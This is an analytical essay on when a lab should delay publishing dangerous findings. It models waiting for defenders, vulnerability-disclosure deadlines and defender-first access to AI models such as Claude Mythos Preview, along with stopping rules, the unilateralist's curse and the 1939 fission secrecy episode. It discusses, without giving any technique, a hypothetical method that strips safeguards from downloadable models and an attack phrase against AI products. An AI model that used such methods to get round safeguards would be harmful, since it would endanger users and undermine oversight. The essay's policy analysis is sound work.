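With no fixed cost, a short delay is worthwhile when Lμ > b. The rediscovery rate affects how much the lab gains by waiting, but not whether it should wait.

| Average time to rediscovery | Chance that the fix comes first | Gain from waiting | Gain if c = 0.5 |
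|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 100% | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 12 months | 80% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 67% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 month | 25% | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 week | 7% | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 1 day | 1% | 0.10 | −0.40 |

When rivals are a month away from the same finding, the lab should still wait, even though the delay will probably fail. Each month of waiting saves an expected 4 benefit-months (12 × 1/3) and forgoes 1. Once a rival publishes, both the saving and the loss stop, so the risk of being overtaken is no reason to publish sooner.

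If delay has a fixed cost, the rediscovery rate matters again, because the lab incurs that cost in full however short the wait. With c = 0.5, the lab breaks even when rivals take about five days on average to find the same thing. Many of the Linux bugs that several people report within days of each other would be rediscovered too soon for a delay to be worthwhile.

The gain here comes from publication becoming safer during the wait, not from learning. In Traeger's terms, it is pure postponement value, which is positive for the phrase but was −0.4 for the audit method.

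### Why rediscovery mattered more for the audit method

Publishing an audit method does harm each month until a rival would have published it anyway, so a lab prevents little harm by delaying when a rival is close behind. The damage from the phrase depends on whether the companies are ready when it comes out, because unprepared companies suffer the whole loss, whoever publishes. If the lab waits and the companies finish preparing even a day before a rival publishes, they avoid all of it.

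The result also depends on the assumption that the fix could arrive at any time. If the companies always took exactly three months, a rival who was a month away on average would beat them 95% of the time. Waiting would then lose 0.35 benefit-months instead of gaining 2.25, and the lab would break even if rediscovery took about 1.3 months on average. Most real defenses lie between these extremes. One company may block the phrase within days while another has to retrain its model. When rivals are close, the lab should ask how soon the first useful protection could be ready, as well as how long the whole job will take.

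Waiting may also not be worthwhile if the fix is slow or partial. With the lab's numbers and no fixed cost, waiting is worthwhile only if the companies need less than 12 months on average to fix the problem. If they need three months on average, the fix must prevent more than a quarter of the damage.

### Defenders who need the publication

The assumption that fails most often is that defenders can prepare without publication. The holder of the finding may not know every defender. Those it does tell may need help from outsiders, or may struggle to get money and staff for a threat they cannot describe to colleagues. Some cannot prepare in secret. Bitcoin's developers, for example, work in public and need wide agreement before they change the currency's signature scheme.

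Publication can speed up a defense, which reduces the damage that waiting avoids. The 12 benefit-months of damage come from 4 a month over the three months the companies need to finish a fix. If public pressure and outside help got the fix finished in one month, publishing now would do only 4 benefit-months of damage. If the companies still need three months in private, and rivals are six months away, waiting then gains 0.67 benefit-months instead of 6. If they need six months in private, waiting loses 1.0 benefit-months.

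More generally, let D be the damage per month while the phrase is public and unfixed, and let μ′ be the rate at which defenders finish after publication. With no fixed cost, waiting is better if

D × μ/μ′ > b

With D = 4 and b = 1, a delay is worthwhile only if the companies can work in private at more than a quarter of the speed they would reach after publication. This threshold doesn't depend on the rediscovery rate either. If the companies can do nothing before publication, μ is zero, and waiting six months for a rival to find the same thing only loses six benefit-months.

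A holder can often improve this ratio by briefing more people. Each person briefed may speed up the defense and reduce what the public loses by waiting, because some of the people who would have used the publication already have the information. But each of them could also leak it.

### How long to give a vendor

The companies in the example work at a fixed speed, but a real vendor chooses how hard to work. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who decides how long to keep a software flaw secret and a vendor who decides when to release a patch. In practice, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, acts as the planner.

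The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically releases the patch later than is best for society. The planner should therefore shorten the protected period to speed up the patch. The best policy is a deadline somewhere between immediate disclosure and open-ended secrecy. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves in other ways, such as by switching off the affected feature, the planner should disclose sooner.

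In the lab's case, a deadline could double the gain from waiting. If the companies would take six months on average to get ready without a deadline and three months with one, and rivals are six months from the same finding, waiting gains 3.0 benefit-months without the deadline and 6.0 with it. The deadline works only if the vendor believes that the holder will publish on the day, even if the vendor isn't ready and publishing would hurt its customers.

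Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the software industry's convention of disclosing a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) gives three conditions for such a delay to work: attackers must not already know the flaw, vendors must patch it faster than others rediscover it, and attackers must take long enough to turn a released patch into an attack that users have time to update. AI makes all three harder to meet. In particular, the time attackers need to work backward from a patch has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

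The second condition is stricter than necessary for the lab's race. The lab should wait for the companies even when rivals usually win, if the loss is large enough and the fixed drawbacks of waiting are small.

### Letting defenders have the model first

Landolt and colleagues apply the same idea to whole AI models. In their game, a lab chooses how many weeks to give defenders sole access to a new model that attackers could also use. The two sides then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. Attackers must either find a flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backward from it. Defenders must find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine more weeks to install everywhere.

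Each step's chance of succeeding in a given week depends on the model that side is using. The researchers estimated these probabilities for five models, including Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing one by each step's probability and adding the results gives the average time, in weeks, for a single flaw.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until attackers have an exploit | Weeks until defenders ship a patch |
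|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Everyone | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders only | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving everyone the new model speeds up both sides, but it increases the attackers' lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Giving it only to defenders puts them 1.5 weeks ahead. The researchers conclude that defenders benefit from having a more capable model than attackers, and that improving both sides' models equally barely helps them.

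With two flaws, the best window of defender-first access for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which lowers the frequency of attacks in the game from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the median best window is 12 weeks. When the researchers varied the probabilities to reflect their uncertainty, having some window was best in 95% of trials for this release, and in 80% to 95% across four successive releases.

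The model has a serious gap because it leaves out rediscovery. It assumes that attackers stay one generation behind until the window closes, and that they cannot steal the new AI model, build an equivalent or download one from a rival. But the downloadable GLM 5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after about four months, so the later weeks of a 168-day window might not have protected anyone.

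The numbers are also uncertain. The language model GPT-5.1 produced the weekly probabilities by playing five imaginary experts who read test results and gave estimates. No public data exist for the cost of delay, so the researchers picked a value from the range in which a limited window is best. They warn that their calibration identifies a good strategy rather than a precise duration. The finding that defenders should go first is more reliable than the 168-day figure because it follows mostly from defenders having more steps to complete.

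### Whether defenders finish in time

Commey's model also allows attackers to catch up during a defender-first window. Selected defenders deploy their protection at a rate μ, attackers obtain an equivalent model at a rate λ_S, and the developer releases the model to everyone after a window of length W. The chance that defenders deploy before both of the other events is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)W))

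The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, as in the lab's example. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Even a long delay can do little good if attackers are much faster than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year delay succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better. At his baseline rates, where defenders need about five months and attackers nearly thirteen, the chance of success is 60% for a six-month delay, 70% for a year and 72% with no limit. Faster deployment would help these defenders much more than a second year of delay.

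Commey also proves that the best window shrinks to zero as attackers catch up faster and faster, provided that the head start is its only benefit and every delay does some harm. But if waiting has no fixed cost, the lab should wait for the companies however close its rivals are. The results differ because the lab's wait ends when a rival publishes the phrase, and the public then stops losing the benefit. If attackers find the phrase in secret, the lab doesn't know and keeps waiting.

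Suppose that attackers find the phrase secretly at a rate ν, that they do as much damage as publication would allow, and that no rival publishes. Waiting then gains

Lμ/(μ + ν) − b/μ

If attackers take six months on average to rediscover the finding, the lab gains 5.0 benefit-months by delaying, compared with 6.0 if the same people would have published it. If they take one month, the lab gains nothing, compared with 2.25. So the lab can ignore the rediscovery rate when deciding whether to delay only if the people who rediscover the finding make it public. A lab that mainly fears secret attackers needs to know how close they are to finding it.

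The formula treats one deployment as typical of all deployments. It leaves out fixes that don't work, recipients who leak the model and defenders who deploy at different speeds. It also assumes that the two sides progress independently, although a new downloadable model could help both on the same day. The best window at Commey's baseline rates is 1.72 years, close to the two-year limit he set, and he advises against reading it as a recommendation.

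### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried what these models describe with Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026 (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The project gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in critical software. It started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more organizations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

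Anthropic held the model back because it expected others to catch up. It wrote in May that many AI companies would soon have equally capable models, and that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of them. The delay was meant to give defenders a head start before somebody else released such a model.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got results quickly. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), published on 21 April, reports that Firefox 150, released that week, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. The team had fixed 22 in Firefox 148 while working with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* classifies 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared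 with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

These flaws were less alarming than one might expect from the total, because attackers usually need to combine several to take over the browser. Mozilla was close to an ideal recipient. It controls its own code, pays engineers to repair it and can send updates to its users. It also normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

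Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Openwall (2026) recorded 1,596 flaws of all severities reported by that date, of which 97 had been patched. By 2 November, the company's public dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws across 680 projects and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had risen from 6% to only 12%.

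Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious flaw is a poor measure of these maintainers' speed, because in May it could include only flaws they had already fixed. Even if all 629 patched flaws were among the 1,596 reported by 22 May, only 39% of those reported would have been fixed after more than five months. Some of the reports are mistaken, and the company may have missed patches that maintainers released quietly, so the true share is somewhat higher.

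Critics have drawn harsher conclusions. In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking outsiders to trust it without details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 15 new fixes since September, while the company added nearly 12,000 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received, rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

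Some of this criticism is overstated. VulnCheck compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of those findings. The company had reported only 5,087 to maintainers, who can't patch flaws that nobody has reported. Cornelißen adds that the public figures cover only open-source software, so they omit whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

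The critics are right that repair has fallen far behind discovery. Anthropic itself says progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws. Every new report goes to the same few maintainers, so the more a discoverer finds, the longer each fix takes. In the lab's formula, μ is therefore not a fixed property of a flaw. Paid staff who fix their own company's code are much quicker. Customers of an Anthropic security tool used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks.

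The head start clearly helped Mozilla, which fixed a large batch of flaws before the model was public. Its value for open-source software depends on how many of the remaining flaws maintainers fix before attackers with similar models find them, which the published counts don't measure.

### Repairing DNA-order screening first

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project was also easy to repeat. Horvitz's group estimated that some people could reproduce its work on redesigned toxins within a few hours. The group still did not publish in 2023, which suggests that likely rediscovery is not a sufficient reason to publish.

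Horvitz's group treated the finding like a software flaw, working confidentially on better screening for ten months before publishing in October 2025. That was almost two years after Horvitz first asked the question, and no other group had published the result before his did.

The project met the conditions for a delay unusually well. Only a few organizations ran the vulnerable software, and the group could reach them directly. Those organizations could also improve the software without replacing their equipment. With b = 1, a ten-month delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten benefit-months of loss. But publishing earlier would probably have had little public benefit, because the people who most needed the information already had it.

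Nobody knows whether anyone would have misused an earlier publication, so any estimate of the loss avoided is a guess. Still, the case shows that defenders can sometimes finish their work before publication, even when the finding is easy to repeat.

### Conditions for a short delay

Glasswing and the Paraphrase Project differed most in how many defenders had to act and how busy those defenders already were. The table lists these and the other conditions that determine whether a short delay is worthwhile when rediscovery is likely.

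| What matters | Favors a short delay | Defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing in private | Defenders can start as soon as the holder tells them | Defenders need publication to learn of the danger or get help |
| Speed of the defense | Useful protection could be ready within days or weeks | Every defense takes longer than rivals are likely to need |
| Size of the loss | The avoidable loss exceeds what the public forgoes in the average time to build the defense | The loss is small, or the fix prevents little of it |
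| Who rediscovers the finding | Rivals who would publish it | Attackers who would soon use it in secret |
| Number of defenders | A few organizations that control their own systems | Many maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle |
| Installing the fix | Updates reach most users quickly | The patch reveals the flaw, and users install it slowly |
| Fixed cost of delay | Close to zero | More than a very short wait could save |

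## When should the waiting stop, and who should decide?

A lab that is waiting for other companies to fix a weakness can publish once the fix is out, but a lab that is waiting to learn more may have no clear point at which to stop. The two-month test of the audit method was supposed to produce a result on a known date, but many real tests consist of trying a variant on one model after another. A month without bad news then shows only that the testers have found nothing yet. Critics can therefore object that the option argument always supports waiting another month, because publication will be just as irreversible then and there will always be something left to learn.

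### A stopping rule

The objection fails because each month without evidence of harm makes waiting another month less valuable. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm and, if the audit method is harmful, reveals this at a constant rate ν per month. With ν = 0.5, the test takes two months on average to reveal a harmful method. If it finds nothing, the lab's estimate of the chance of harm falls from 20% to 13% after one month, 8% after two and 5% after three.

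Others still find and publish the method at the rediscovery rate λ, so a publication has an average lead time of 1/λ months. Compared with publishing today, waiting a little longer has these effects, each expressed as a rate per month:

- The public loses an expected benefit of (1 − p)b.
- The public avoids an expected harm of ph.
- With probability pν, the test exposes a harmful method. The lab then keeps it private and prevents harm for the rest of the lead time, which is worth h/λ.

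Waiting is worthwhile as long as ph + pνh/λ is greater than (1 − p)b. Rearranging this gives the rule that the lab should publish once the odds of harm have fallen to

p/(1 − p) = b / [h(1 + ν/λ)]

With the lab's usual numbers (b = 1, h = 3, a starting p of 0.2) and rivals six months away on average, the right-hand side is 1/12. The odds of harm fall to 1/12 after about 2.2 months, when the chance of harm is about 8%.

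| Average time to rediscovery | Publish when the chance of harm falls to | Wait if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5% | 3.3 months |
| 6 months | 8% | 2.2 months |
| 3 months | 12% | 1.3 months |
| 1 month | 18% | 1 week |
| 2 weeks | 21% | None |

In the six-month case, each month of waiting at first saves an expected 2.4 benefit-months and gives up 0.8. After three quiet months, another month saves only 0.6 and gives up 0.9. Publishing at once is worth 1.2 benefit-months, and following the rule is worth 2.5. A lab that kept granting itself extensions until six months had passed would get 1.7, and one that waited longer than about eight months would do worse than if it had published on the first day.

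If rivals are six months away, this lab waits at most about 2.5 quiet months under the rule, whatever the value of ν, because a very slow test is not worth waiting for and a fast one soon gives a result. Greater harm lengthens the wait, but slowly. Each doubling of h adds about 1.4 months, so a method ten times as harmful would justify waiting 6.8 months instead of 2.2.

Tests also cannot detect every harmful case. If this one could detect only half of the harmful cases, the lab should stop waiting slightly sooner, after about 1.8 months. The chance of harm would still be 15%, but more testing would not detect the other half.

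The estimate falls only while someone is testing. If no one is, ν is zero and the rule becomes a comparison of expected benefit with expected harm. A lab that isn't testing cannot say it is waiting to learn, though it may still have good reason to withhold a finding that looks harmful on balance.

### Why a lab may wait too long

The rule counts everyone's benefits and harms, while a company counts its own. Suppose the lab counts the full harm of publishing, because people would blame it, but only a quarter of the public's benefit. It would then wait 5.0 months instead of 2.2. If it counted the whole benefit but gained half a benefit-month for every month that rivals could not copy its method, it would wait 3.9 months. If it gained a full benefit-month each month, it would never publish, even once it was sure that the method was harmless.

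Commercial motives can delay publication even when danger is not in question, as Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers shows. When the Financial Times reported the embargo in April 2025, the company also required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), three former scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or make its Gemini model look weak beside OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of the withheld work exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

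DeepMind defended the changes, saying it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. It gave this commercial reason openly, so the policy is not an example of a business secret disguised as a safety measure. But if a company did use safety as a disguise, outsiders would see the same six-month delay. According to the Partnership on AI, one way publication policies can go wrong is that a company adopts an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property and justifies it in the name of responsibility.

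The papers a company delays give outsiders some evidence of whether it is delaying them for safety. A study in which Gemini performs worse than a rival doesn't help anyone cause harm, so there would be no safety reason to delay it. A paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's models is harder to judge, because attackers might use it and a short delay could give OpenAI time to respond.

Commercial caution can also hold up safety work. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can defeat AI models, left DeepMind a few weeks before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become much harder, and that he had published his work only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He thinks research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default. Carlini was moving to a competitor, Anthropic, and kept the details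 of his complaints private. Still, delaying publication in his field deprives defenders of information they could use.

Companies have reasons to publish too early as well. The Partnership on AI mentions reputation and the pressure on researchers to publish. It also mentions the temptation to withhold harmless work because withholding feels cautious. A lab could therefore publish too early or wait too long, but when a method would help competitors, the lab's incentives mostly favor withholding it.

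### When several parties hold the finding

A lab can follow the rule and still have its delay cut short, because anyone else who has the finding can publish it. Suppose three labs have the audit method and put the chance of harm at 20%, 10% and 5%. Outsiders are six months away from having it, and each lab applies the rule to its own estimate. The lab at 20% would wait 2.2 months and the lab at 10% about two and a half weeks, but the lab at 5% would publish today. If the three had used the average of their estimates, they would have waited about four weeks.

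*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this problem arises even when every holder cares only about the common good. In the paper's model, each holder estimates the value of an action with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If publishing is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error, a single holder has a 16% chance of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that at least one holder does so is about 50% with four holders and 82% with ten. This can happen without bias or recklessness because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and that estimate tends to be too high.

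They suggest that holders share their evidence, although this may spread the dangerous information, or take a vote and accept the result. If the holders cannot communicate, each can imagine how the others would vote, or require a higher estimated value before acting. In one of their examples, a holder should act only if its estimate of the value of acting exceeds zero by about half the typical error when there are two holders, and by the full error when there are four.

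The opposite problem arises when several people must all approve a paper, because the most pessimistic of them decides. Four independent approvers with the same typical error would block about half of the papers whose true value was as far above zero as the harmful paper's was below it. DeepMind's reported requirement for multiple approvals could therefore stop many good papers even if every approver were trying to serve the public.

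Bostrom and his co-authors concede a serious objection to their own advice, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among those with access to them. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and his colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse offset this bias.

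Ellsberg's case differs from the audit method because the officials who could have leaked the papers worked for the institution that the leak would embarrass, so the majority view among them was a poor guide to the public interest. If all the labs holding a finding gain from silence, a vote among them is a poor guide for the same reason, and people outside the industry should have a say.

### The fission papers

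Physicists faced this problem in 1939, soon after the discovery that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction could follow, perhaps making a bomb possible. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs what the physicists did from their letters, cables and later recollections.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the results from Nazi Germany. On 2 February he warned Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing, and said he would cable if they agreed to. By mid-March Joliot's group and a Columbia University group that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi had separately found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong but said he would accept the majority's wish, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers. Joliot's group had received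 no cable, so it assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and it published.

Szilard and his friends still hoped to conceal how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. At the end of March they cabled a full proposal to Paris. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual to protect their claim to be first, but the journals would delay publication. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

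Joliot refused. He first cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", then that he preferred to publish. On 22 April his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission appeared in *Nature*. It persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

Joliot's group refused to delay publication partly because it believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. It also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as it knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, it might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, and a news release had wrongly suggested that a team in Washington had already announced the same discovery. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*,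 instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that was sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement. On either account, Joliot acted partly because he thought the secret was already escaping. One holder's more optimistic view helped end the delay, as the curse predicts, but so did the fear of coming second.

The proposal also set no workable end to the waiting. It would have delayed printing "until it is certain that no harmful consequences to be feared". A lab that took this condition literally would never publish, because the estimated chance of harm never reaches zero, however many months pass without incident.

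Secrecy worked better in 1940, when war made the danger clear. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually made the same request. Later that year German scientists measured carbon's absorption, got a value much too high, and gave up on graphite. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

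The botulinum researchers' secrecy let an exaggerated danger go uncorrected, while withholding the graphite measurement kept an enemy from discovering its mistake. Fermi and Pegram could not have counted on that mistake, so the outcome shows how much withholding a measurement can matter, but not that anyone had calculated the value of doing so.

In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee released harmless papers, circulated sensitive ones among a few physicists, and expected to publish those later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled what American journals printed on fission, and the government took no part. Like Szilard's proposal, Breit's plan relied on the journals and protected the credit of authors who waited, but it had a committee decide which papers were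 dangerous. The plan no longer needed Joliot's consent, because French and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out. It also came after the German invasion of France, which changed many minds.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed from foreign journals that leading physicists in the United States had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. Soviet intelligence had other evidence by then. Flerov could infer from the silence what the physicists were working on, but not what they had found.

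### Who should decide

In the fission case, the decision passed from the authors to a senior colleague and then to a committee of physicists. A lab today has a similar choice of who decides.

| Who decides | Information | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Know the finding best, but seldom have training in risk assessment | Usually want credit, which favors publishing | To colleagues and their employer |
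| Internal board | Sees all the details and can consult security staff | Members depend on a company that may gain from silence | To management, seldom to the public |
| Outside reviewers | Bring other expertise, but see what the holder shows them | Less commercial stake, unless they work with rivals | Can speak publicly if their agreements allow it |
| Government | May know about adversaries and about other labs' secret findings | May want to use the finding or avoid embarrassment | To legislatures and courts, though secrecy limits scrutiny |

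Authors are well placed to explain how a finding works and estimate how hard it was to make, but less suited to judging who would misuse it. They may also be unable to object in public if their employer overrules them. In November 2026, DeepMind employees protested against contract terms that restrict criticism of the company for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that it does not enforce the clause against former employees and that it has revised its contracts for new staff. The protesters want the older contracts revised as well.

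An internal board can act quickly without spreading the finding. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose that each AI lab set up such a board with members from its technical safety, governance and security teams, and suggest a time limit for reviews, such as two weeks. Each lab would choose whether the board's decisions bind its leaders. They acknowledge that members who know their leaders are eager to publish may fear retaliation for advising against it. The same fear could keep members from saying it is time to publish a finding when the lab profits from keeping it secret.

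A safety team's position in a company affects how freely it can judge. Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concern that the team will lose access and independence. A team further from the researchers may be less influenced by their enthusiasm, but it will also learn of their findings later.

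Outside reviewers reduce the company's influence but need access and time. The Partnership on AI suggests a pool of experts, including security specialists, social scientists and representatives of affected communities, who would advise under strict confidentiality agreements. Such agreements protect the finding, but they should let reviewers say publicly that a promised date has passed, because otherwise the public gains little from their independence.

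Governments can know things that no lab knows, such as whether an adversary already has the finding. They can also have conflicts of interest, as the National Security Agency does over weak encryption. Scientists may not follow official advice, either. Wasil and colleagues point out that the US biosecurity board's recommendations were not binding, and that some scientists said they would have published against its advice. National rules also don't remove the unilateralist's curse between countries, because the most permissive government can let its labs publish.

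No single decision-maker is best by every criterion. For a finding like the audit method, the best choice is probably one senior person inside the lab who is not responsible for the products that secrecy would protect. At least one outside reviewer should see the evidence and the deadline. A government should have the final say only when it has information that changes the estimate of harm, or when it has to organize the defense. When a few labs know that they share a finding, they can decide together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in consultation with the US government. That removes the curse between those two companies, but they noted that labs outside the United States are also doing research.

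### A question, a date and a name

A decider with a conflict of interest can do less damage if the lab has written down its reasons before the results come in. For the audit method, a short record would be enough:

- **Question.** Does the variant remove the safeguards from any of the 30 downloadable models in the test plan?
- **Date.** Ten weeks from the start of testing, based on the stopping rule and the lab's current estimates.
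- **Decider.** The head of safety research, by name.

If the date arrives and the test has found no harm, the lab should publish unless the decider signs a new record. That record should give a new date, the current estimate of the chance of harm, and the question that further testing would answer. An extension is reasonable if the team has tested only 10 of the 30 models, because the weeks without testing did not lower the estimate, or if rivals turn out to be much further away than the lab thought. General unease is not enough, since it would justify another extension a month later just as well.

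What happens by default when the waiting period ends matters as much as when it ends. Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers store a risky paper in a private, time-stamped repository until another team publishes the same finding. If a set time passes first, the researchers may publish. This protects their claim to credit, but a lab that always waits for a rival loses its entire lead time, even on findings that prove harmless. Because publishing after the set time is optional, the lab can also keep postponing it. A duty to publish or explain would prevent the lab from extending the delay without giving a reason.

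While the finding is secret, the lab can keep the record private but deposit a copy with its outside reviewer and publish a dated fingerprint of it, as Google did with its quantum circuits. When the finding comes out, anyone can check what the lab said it was waiting for and whether it moved the date. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced no date for publishing their cryptographic methods or for reconsidering their decision to withhold them. They may have good reason to wait until most systems have newer encryption, but they could state that condition, and name the person who will judge when it is met, without revealing anything about the weaknesses.
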